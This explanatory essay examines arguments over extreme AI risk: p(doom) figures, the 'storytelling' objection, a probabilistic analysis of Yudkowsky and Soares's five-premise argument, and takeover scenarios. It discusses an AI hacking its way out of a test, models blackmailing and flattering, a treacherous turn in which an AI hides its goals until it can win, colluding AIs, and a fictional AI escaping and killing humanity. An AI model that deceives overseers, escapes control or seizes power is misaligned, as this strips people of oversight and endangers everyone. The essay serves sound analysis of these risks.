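# Qualitative and quantitative reasoning about the risk from superintelligent AI, and the charge that it is storytelling

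## The dispute over stories and numbers in AI risk

Extreme AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence kills all or most people, or permanently takes control from them. The worry centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past disasters. People who argue about it rely instead on scenarios, experiments on present systems, mathematical models, surveys, personal estimates and reasoning from general premises. Some conclude that superintelligence would probably or almost certainly destroy humanity, often without using any numbers. Critics call this storytelling rather than risk analysis, and they also object to the numbers when arguments include them.

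Both objections reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He rated the risk from existing models as low, GDN Online reported, and did not explain how extinction would happen.

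Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's figure was ordinary by the standards of the field. Axios listed it alongside estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI; as high as 20% from Elon Musk; and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. People call all such figures p(doom), but they measure different things. Hinton's is the chance of human extinction, while Amodei's is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean that everyone dies.

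The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, found the whole discussion fantastical. He wanted urgent legislation against AI's dangers, by which he meant fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright. Others objected to the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists here, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that the 10% "sounds scientific" and so makes a wild claim seem authoritative. Shendruk also gave the deadline as 2030, confusing Hubinger's horizon of a decade with Coxon's, which was the end of the decade. The slip is small, but it cuts the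 period by more than half.

The two complaints lead to opposite advice. Gold thinks it reasonable to explain how things could go wrong and to warn people, as long as nobody attaches a made-up number. But a scenario without a probability is what other critics mean by storytelling. Ball makes both complaints in one article without contradicting himself, because his objection is that neither the story nor the number comes with a derivation. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to a recent case in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had, and he faulted the media for showing no curiosity about how Hubinger reached 10%.

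### Five objections inside the storytelling charge

The storytelling charge is that arguments for extreme AI risk are speculative narratives rather than risk analysis. It combines five separate objections, and answering one may leave the other four unanswered.

One objection is that advocates leave their premises unstated. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is the vulnerability of the exposed thing to that hazard. The exposure is every human life, but the hazard and the vulnerability are unclear. If AI helps someone design a supervirus, the direct hazard is the virus, and the relevant facts belong to other sciences. Benthall adds that if such a virus is feasible, people might invent it without AI somewhat later,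 so there is more reason for alarm about public health institutions than about AI. This last step is weaker, because the risk over a given decade depends on when the hazard arrives, and easier design also increases the number of people who can try. But it is fair to ask for a specific hazard and a specific route to it, and advocates can provide them by writing down their premises.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that nothing could refute the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a superintelligence that has already turned hostile, which would be an unreasonable demand. In their reading, the book treats a chatbot's friendly behaviour as weak evidence against the claim,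 because training rewards it, but treats blackmail or cheating as confirmation. They compare this to suspecting that the cookies a colleague brings to the office are poisoned, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

Their essay also says that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs being caught plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. That conflicts with calling the theory unfalsifiable, since it would then have failed a prediction. They could consistently object that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory after each surprise. The three authors make this accusation too, and readers could check it against what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before language models existed.

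*AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), attributes much of the debate's influence to its emotional, dramatic and potentially tragic plot. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a vivid example from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the passage, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, lets them spread silently, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then hunt down the survivors, including sailors on submarines. The spray and the submarines make the passage memorable, but each is another thing that has to happen, so they can only lower the probability of that exact sequence. Bareis and colleagues infer the persuasive effect from the texts and did not test it on readers. Their sample also ends in September 2024 and excludes blogs and books,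 where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place.

Ball raises the fourth objection, that no probability is derived, when he describes Hubinger's number as "plucked out of thin air". Josh Marshall made the same point in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, comparing the estimates to late-night talk in a student dormitory by people with no framework for assigning them. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls them "moods with decimal points". The objection applies both to arguments that contain no number and to numbers given without an argument, as in Hubinger's post. In its simple form, it would not apply to a published calculation, although the inputs might still be guesses.

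The last objection concerns motive. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that talk of extinction is mainly an ideological distraction from the concentration of data and computing power, and that it lets the dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a milder charge, blaming an industry that has set the terms of the debate for years, and elsewhere Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Many people were less generous in September. Axios noted that some took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon had expected this accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", in a passage that PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced.

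The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, thinks the motive story is plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he replies that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If so, profit does not explain why the belief arose, though it could still explain why companies repeat it now. Either way, a person's motive affects how far to trust their word, but not whether their premises are true. Sceptics have motives too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published their essay on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an analysis of manifesto-style texts, finds narratives with built-in assumptions among those who warn of catastrophe, those who want to accelerate AI, and those who stress present harms. Because all three groups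 tell stories, the presence of a story is a poor way to tell a bad argument from a good one.

### Risk, probability and deep uncertainty

Risk analysts usually treat risk as probability combined with severity, and in the simplest version they multiply the two:

expected loss = probability × size of loss

With roughly eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives. A 0.1% chance is an expected loss of eight million, so someone can think extinction very unlikely and still want to spend a great deal on preventing it. In this calculation, the certain death of 800 million people is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, but many people would not treat the two as equal, because only extinction leaves nobody to recover.

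The probability in that formula can be a frequency, the share of cases in which an event happens. Airlines can count flights and crashes, and epidemiologists, in Gold's comparison, had previous outbreaks to study during the COVID debates. There are no cases of extinction by AI to count. Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 expressing a person's confidence in a claim. Ball's remark that plucking numbers from the air "is not how probabilities work" is right about frequencies, but a person can state and defend a subjective probability without a record of past cases.

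People also often give such numbers to one-off events. To convey how high Alexander's own estimate is (between one in five and one in three), Pinker compares it with a prediction market's odds that Marco Rubio wins the Republican nomination in 2028. Those odds aren't based on a frequency either. But the market has a date on which everyone will learn the answer, and its traders lose money if they are wrong. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and researchers disagree about how much a personal estimate means without those checks.

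Many disputes about p(doom) turn on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The rule that connects them is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) reads "the probability of B given A". Take A to be the arrival of superintelligence within ten years and B to be extinction, and suppose for simplicity that nothing else could cause it. One person gives A a 50% chance and B a 20% chance if A happens. Another gives A only 10% but thinks B certain if it does. Both report a p(doom) of 10%, and they disagree about everything that went into it. The first might put money into making superintelligence safe. The second would see no point in that, and would try to stop anyone from building it.

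AI risk is a case of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. Even the list of outcomes is unsettled. Benthall mocks the researcher Samuel Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" because it is hard to say what else would be similarly bad. Bareis and colleagues think that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. In these conditions a single figure is easy to misread. Axios explained that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear a safety rating and think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Someone who gives a bare figure of 10% may have weighed a good deal of evidence or may have very little idea.

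### Four strengths of conclusion

Much of the dispute comes from people who defend a claim of one strength but attack or announce a stronger or weaker one. Four strengths are worth distinguishing. The numerical boundaries below are conventions, and the threshold for "not negligible" depends on the stakes.

| Strength | Rough meaning | What an argument must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | Above zero | One route to the outcome that contradicts nothing we know |
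| Not negligible | High enough to change what a careful person does; for extinction, 1% or even less | At least one route that is not wildly improbable |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Routes to disaster that together outweigh all the routes to safety |
| Nearly certain | About 95% or higher | The failure of almost every route to safety |

The same ladder applies to sceptics. A critic needs only one fairly plausible route to safety to refute the claim that disaster is "nearly certain", but the chance of disaster could still be 60%. Carrying on as normal is justified only if the critic can also refute the claim that the risk is "not negligible", which takes a much stronger argument.

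Within two sentences, Hubinger went from saying that AI "could" kill all humans to putting the chance above 10%. A coherent story supports the first claim but does little to support the second. Coxon went from "could kill us all" to claiming that no other human activity is as dangerous, a ranking that requires some idea of the probabilities. The position of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, is harder to classify. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the near term, which sounds like "not negligible". Axios quotes him as saying that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people "could" then die. So he thinks that loss of control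 is more likely than not if alignment doesn't improve before superintelligence is built, and that mass death is possible after that. A hurried reader will think he expects most people to die.

Reporters also understate claims. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported Hubinger's "more than 10%" as a "non-zero chance", a phrase that could also describe a chance of one in a trillion.

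Critics sometimes overstate the claims they dispute. El Louadi writes that *AI 2027* and the Yudkowsky and Soares book both assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete. That fits the book, but Alexander, who coauthored *AI 2027*, gives extinction at most one chance in three. El Louadi also overstates his own conclusion. He observes that nobody has seen AI improve itself in a sustained way in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea, and ends by treating the danger as science fiction. Sixty years without sustained self-improvement does lower the probability of it, but how much depends on how early one would have expected to see it. His observation also dates from November 2025. By September 2026, Axios was reporting a year of great leaps in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research.

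The headline of Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar jump. The article, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that they assume what they need to prove. If so, their conclusion is unproven, but that does not show that superintelligent AI is safe. The review also relies on the claim that language models cannot act in the world, which is no longer true.

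Pinker is more careful in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He says that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, though according to the subtitle the dangers of AI are real. But even if each scenario is absurd, it doesn't follow that AI is safe, because small probabilities can add up. A thousand mutually exclusive scenarios with a chance of one in ten thousand each would add up to 10%.

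Alexander replied that Pinker is the overconfident one. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the two men discussed in 2022 why the language model GPT-3 could not work out that two trophies plus one makes three. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could. This example is a fair point against a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and Alexander cites others like it from 2019 and 2023. It does not raise the probability that a more capable AI would kill anyone, and Alexander needs further premises to argue that.

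## Verbal arguments from general premises

Alexander's reply to Pinker needs further premises about what a more capable AI would do, and the best-known set comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a verbal argument, which goes from stated premises to a conclusion without giving any premise a probability. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

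The claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence. In a review that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when superintelligence will arrive, how anyone will build it, or by what steps it would kill people. Someone who thinks nobody will manage to build it could accept the whole argument and still have a p(doom) near zero.

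### The argument and its ancestor

Many of the ideas appear in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a mind kind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, Aaronson calls this thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case too. Bostrom's second idea, instrumental convergence, is that the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. He added that the first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

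Bostrom hedged each step. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future, it "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and it "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit. He concluded that human extinction "could easily" follow. That puts the risk well above negligible but far below certainty.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their premises, and other readers divide the argument differently. One fair reconstruction has five, all about a superintelligence that somebody builds with roughly present methods:

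1. It will pursue goals, because training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to steer towards outcomes.
2. Its goals will not be the ones its makers intended.
3. Achieving those goals will leave no room for people, even if the AI feels no hostility towards them.
4. It will be able to defeat humanity.
5. Nobody will correct the problem in time, because engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work at the first attempt on one that could.

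The second premise rests partly on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for surviving and reproducing but left them craving ice cream. Engineers likewise "grow" a language model by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so what they reward in training may be only loosely related to what the model ends up pursuing. The case for the fourth premise uses another analogy, an imagined cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

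If all five premises are true, everyone dies, so critics have to dispute at least one of them. In this form the argument does not depend on any scenario, including the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable.

### Predicting the endpoint but not the path

People who hear the argument often ask exactly how the AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they do not need to know. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. Nobody who plays against Stockfish can predict its moves, since that would require playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. *Resources for Part II*, on the same website, applies this reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares's own story. It says that each choice they made in writing the story may look plausible, but that a few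 such choices are enough to make that particular path very unlikely.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from the lack of a detailed plan. A chess beginner should expect to lose to Stockfish even if they cannot say how it will win.

But the forecast about Stockfish rests on a lot of knowledge. Chess has fixed rules and a long record of results, which players summarise in Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of points. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* gives Stockfish 14 an estimated rating of 3,549 and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, 2,853. By the standard formula, Carlsen would score about 2% of the points, but there are no ratings from which to calculate how humanity would do against a superintelligence.

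Chess players also start with equal pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* stresses that the program AlphaZero, with a strength of about 3,500, was superhuman only from such equal positions. It estimates that a pawn is worth around 200 rating points, so a grandmaster rated 2,700 would need a head start of four pawns, less than the value of a rook, to have an even chance against AlphaZero. The conversion is crude, but it shows that starting with more pieces can make up for a large gap in skill. Humanity would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. But a chess player cannot recruit the opponent's pieces, whereas an AI could hire people, deceive them or earn money, so its initial disadvantage might not last.

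More importantly, the Stockfish analogy supports the premise that a superintelligence would win a conflict, but gives no reason to think that it would start one or that its goal would be fatal to us. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is easy to predict that smarter AIs will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". With Stockfish, we know that the destination is checkmate.

The authors need a different kind of predictable endpoint for that. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from their introduction, a lottery ticket and an ice cube in hot water. Because nobody knows which numbers will come up, you can confidently predict that your ticket will lose. By analogy, nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, but very few of the things it could want include living people. The lottery forecast works because every ticket is equally likely to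 win. The ice cube melts because nearly all arrangements of its molecules are liquid at that temperature, and nothing keeps them frozen. Engineers, by contrast, train an AI to favour some goals over others. They may do it badly, but the forecast then depends on how badly, which we can't determine by counting the possible goals.

### How doubt adds up

An argument without numbers still has to obey the laws of probability. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved a useful rule about this. Call the uncertainty of a statement the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

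u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + … + u(premise n)

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false, so the conclusion's probability is at least one minus that sum.

| Number of premises | Probability of each | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion |
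| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

As the first row shows, when three premises each seem fairly convincing, at 70%, the conclusion that follows from them is guaranteed only to be at least 10% likely. With five premises at 80%, there is no guarantee at all. These are worst cases, in which no two premises are false together and the conclusion is false whenever a premise is. The real probability is often higher, because a single mistake might undermine several premises at once, or because the conclusion could be true for some other reason.

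In 2023 Pinker made an informal version of this point, complaining that people who worry about AI build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Adams's rule makes the complaint more exact. A critic should add up the doubt in each assumption rather than count the assumptions, because a short chain of dubious assumptions can be weaker than a long chain of nearly certain ones.

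Under this rule, if the book's five premises are equally uncertain, each must be 99% certain to guarantee that the conclusion is at least 95% likely. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That claim also requires a sixth premise, that someone builds a superintelligence while Roose is alive. For the argument alone to guarantee 99.5%, each of the six premises must be about 99.9% certain. Yudkowsky could answer that he has other grounds for the conclusion, but he would then have to state them.

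Adams's rule covers only valid arguments, and some persuasive chains are not valid. People often reason that A makes B likely, B makes C likely, and so A makes C likely. Suppose an aviary holds a hundred birds, of which ten are penguins and the other ninety can fly. Every penguin there is a bird, and a bird there has a 90% chance of being able to fly, but no penguin can fly. The chain fails because penguins are an unusual kind of bird, and a chain about AI can fail in the same way. Suppose that present methods usually produce minds with unintended goals, and that most minds with unintended goals would be deadly. It does not follow that present methods usually produce deadly minds, because an AI whose goals differ only slightly from the intended ones may be unusual among minds with unintended goals. To repair the argument, its proponents must show that the unintended goals that present methods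 produce are usually deadly.

Critics can't use Adams's bound to show that a conclusion is improbable, because it only sets a lower limit on the conclusion's probability. Showing that a premise is doubtful reduces that limit, perhaps to zero, but a lower limit of zero is compatible with any probability. Similarly, an animal that isn't a penguin may still be a bird. A refutation does remove whatever support the argument gave, so someone who believed in doom only because of the book should return to the probability they would have held without it, which depends on their other evidence.

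### Would it have goals?

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls arguing mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks he offered little more than first-layer objections, the ones that occur to people when they begin to think about the subject. The next layer consists of the standard replies, followed by the replies to those, and so on. Gowers is still very uncertain about the risk, and asks only that people who dismiss it for first-layer reasons find out what the answers are and reply to them.

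The standard rejoinder is that the argument does not require feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish "wants" to win only in the sense that it defends its pieces and exploits openings. The rejoinder also applies to a question that Shermer (2026) lists in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* for a podcast interview with Pinker, which is whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Bostrom would answer that it need not, since power is useful as a means to almost any goal.

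In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks how strongly an AI system with a goal would pursue it. An ideal maximiser always does whatever best serves its goal, so it has a use for every resource it can get. No physical system can be an ideal maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Real systems lie on a spectrum, which for thermostats runs from the ordinary kind to one that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. A system could tidy houses or run a business quite well without being anywhere near the extreme end. Grace also argues that companies have a reason not to build extreme maximisers, because if such systems are dangerous, their smaller failures will annoy customers long before they threaten humanity.

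The best reply also concerns commercial demand. Grace imagined an economy in which customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, as image generators do. Three years later, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper described AI agents that run social media accounts and vending machines, and companies that want "AI employees" able to act alone in every way a human employee can. Piper thinks superintelligence is very dangerous, but she also thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about their assumption that nobody can soon build something superintelligent at answering questions that has no long-term goals of its own. Many of their most thoughtful opponents expect a much better ChatGPT, not a hostile machine that people would have to outwit.

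Commercial pressure makes it likely that AIs will pursue goals over days or months. But as Grace notes, the argument depends on longer-term goals, because someone who cares only about their current chess game has no reason to take over the world first. Training might produce such goals by accident, but it is hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that it will.

### Would the goals be deadly?

Barnett and colleagues criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think this is closer to how a brain learns, and they argue that upbringing predicts a person's values fairly well. For example, someone raised where everyone condemns lending at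 interest will probably condemn it too. S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong who annotated the whole essay, replies that societies have also condemned extramarital sex without preventing it. The exchange weakens both analogies. Evolution still shows that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another, so misalignment is possible. But the differences that Barnett and colleagues describe make evolution poor evidence for the book's claim that AI is "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned".

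They also say that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, is recognisably human and is therefore evidence against "alien" drives. S.K. replies that human drives would not be very reassuring, given that ordinary people in Germany took part in genocide. This seems right. The conclusion depends on whether an AI's goals would be fatal if it had overwhelming power, not on how strange they are. But human drives would undermine the lottery argument, because human goals are far from a random draw and most of them involve other people.

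Grace objects that human beings also differ in what they value, and we do not usually think it a catastrophe if someone else's values shape the future. Some goals that differ from ours are therefore acceptable, and the argument has to show that AI's goals will differ too much to be among them. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile, since a future that preserved everything we care about except our dislike of boredom might consist of one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, even though programs that learn faces from examples almost never leave out the nose.

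The usual reply distinguishes knowing what people value from caring about it. An AI could learn very accurately what we value and use that knowledge to predict us. Grace accepts a version of this reply. If training produces a system that understands its situation and fakes the right goals until it is free, its real goals could be almost anything, however close the imitation. The main uncertainty in this premise is therefore how often training would produce such a system.

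Even if an AI has goals, it does not follow that it would kill people to achieve them. Grace, for example, would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would help a little, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that conquest would be far easier for a superintelligence, and that people might die as a side effect of its factories and waste heat, or because they could build a rival. Grace agrees that it would be easier, but to support the premise, it must be so much easier that it goes from laughable to obviously the best move for nearly any goal. The verbal argument includes no estimate of how much easier it would be.

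She also repeats the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from ours, and corporations can do far more than any individual, yet nobody concludes that they will exterminate us. One can answer that corporations consist of human beings, or that they are not clever or single-minded enough. Each answer is reasonable, but it must then be added as a premise, and people can ask whether the first superhuman AIs would really differ from corporations in that respect.

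### Would it win?

Piper finds this the strongest part of the book but prefers a version drawn from parenting. A five-year-old who plans to lock a parent in a room and eat ice cream doesn't know which details give the plan away. Many plans for containing a superintelligence look to her like a kindergarten class's plan to steal cookies. Even a perfect plan would need people to follow it, and people already run AI-written code on their own computers without reading it.

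Pinker rejects the idea behind such comparisons. In the passage Alexander quotes, he says that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to omniscience. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

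Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He adds that mental abilities tend to correlate in rats, primates and birds as well as in people, and that the AIs best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He concedes that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for placing the limit at or just below the human level. This answers the charge that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but not the point about experiments. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares do try to answer that point. They expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing data, to rely on simulations, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large, but doubts that a moderately superhuman AI would find it easy to invent something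 like microscopic self-replicating factories.

Another objection is that humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to accumulated knowledge. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because his society has pooled its discoveries for millennia. Even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years. So an AI somewhat cleverer than any person should not be able to outdo a civilisation. Grace also gives the best reply, which is that AIs would probably be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with each other. The objection is strong against one AI slightly above the human level, but weak against millions of copies or something far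 beyond us, which is what the book is about.

According to Robbins, Pinker's November essay treats AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people provide as insurance against an apocalypse, whereas Alexander expects people to hand control to AIs. Physical dependence would protect humanity for as long as the AI needs people and people are willing to withdraw their help. It is not clear how long that would be if AIs ran more and more of the economy. Kraus suggests that other AIs might also resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AIs could collude and leave humans out, since we would not know how to keep any of them on our side. That reply relies on the premise that alignment fails. If that premise is wrong, the premise that a superintelligence would win also becomes less certain, so doubts about the two premises overlap.

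### Is there only one try?

People who already take the danger seriously disagree most sharply about whether mistakes can be corrected in time. Collier's September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, says that the claim that we get only one try depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. Collier adds that the book mentions fast takeoff in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. If AI improves continuously, engineers can learn from each generation before they build the next. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier disagrees.

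Barnett and colleagues press the same objection with examples. Microsoft could resist being shut down, but it could not conquer the world, and they think AIs will probably also go through a long stage of being powerful in some ways and beatable in others. They add that companies made language models more obedient by releasing them, noticing faults and patching them, without any grand solution. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a parable about enslaved dragons, in which even dragons that grew slowly would, as adults, act together to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons mature.

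Yudkowsky seems to be right that the argument does not depend on fast progress. However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and no safety method can have been tested on such a system before then. But if progress is slow, that system will closely resemble the last one that was too weak, and methods that worked on the weaker system should usually work on the stronger one unless something else changes when AI becomes able to defeat us. The most plausible such change is in the AI's incentives. S.K. observes that no present model could survive without humans, so a model that tried to destroy us would gain nothing. An AI with bad goals and good judgement would behave well in every test until resistance could succeed. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, and it can happen after slow progress as well as fast.

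This is a serious reason to distrust good behaviour. It also makes the premise depend on engineers failing to discover the hidden goal by any means before the turn. Kraus suggests that AIs could themselves speed up alignment research. The authors answer that seeing a problem is different from fixing it, that an AI able to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds the last claim rather bold and thinks it hard to rule out an AI that is useful enough to help and safe enough to use. The authors are claiming that no such AI will exist or that nobody will use one well enough, which is much harder to establish than that the problem is difficult.

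Society could also change before the dangerous system arrives. Kraus notes that in the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, while the world has no meaningful AI regulation and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague. A proof found with AI came in November 2026, two months after Coxon's resignation had spread the fear of extinction to a mass audience, so the real public was at least more alarmed than the fictional one. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". That may be true, but near certainty is justified only if alarm almost always fails to prevent disaster.

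Piper finds another unstated assumption, that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. The proposal for an immediate worldwide ban depends on this assumption, though the prediction of doom does not. The case for a ban also requires less proof than the prediction, just as engineers would ground a plane with a 50% chance of crashing and investigate afterwards.

### Doubting doom and proving safety

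Suppose a sympathetic reader finishes the book 90% sure of each of three premises: that a superintelligence would pursue goals, that these would not be the intended ones, and that it would be able to win. The reader is only 70% sure that its goals would be deadly, and 70% sure that nobody would correct them in time. The doubts add up to 90%, so the argument guarantees only that the probability of everyone dying is at least 10%. If the doubts overlap, the probability could be much higher, perhaps well above half. Either way, "everyone dies" is far stronger than what this reader's beliefs support. Grace judges the basic case similarly. She calls the risk a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could come to think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

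Few of the popular objections try to show that superintelligence is safe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three of them as explicit arguments and found weaknesses in each. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Even if it does, all five premises could still be true. Another is that human frailty is the real danger, because people will misuse AI or trust it too much, but that frailty would also make a takeover easier.

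The third objection is that a disaster would have to pass many checkpoints at which people could intervene. This does address the premise about correction in time, and a critic could turn it into a positive case for safety by naming the checkpoints and showing that at least one would probably hold. Having many checkpoints is not enough by itself, because a single cause, such as an AI hiding its goals or companies racing each other, could defeat them all.

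## Scenarios told as stories

A scenario describes a sequence of events that leads to an outcome. People need such a description before they can name the checkpoints on the way to a disaster. Three works from 2025 contain well-known scenarios about AI, written for different purposes.

### What the writers wanted

Yudkowsky and Soares devote one of their book's three parts to a story about Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. The company gives Sable a large set of mathematical problems to solve. Sable escapes Galvanic's control, spreads, and starts a pandemic that comes in several waves. It later becomes superintelligent, and everyone dies.

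Barnett and colleagues criticize the book for its story. They expected evidence, and complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. But in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part, and that the story ties those arguments together and helps readers who find the danger more real when they can picture it. A critic who finds the plot silly therefore still has to answer those arguments.

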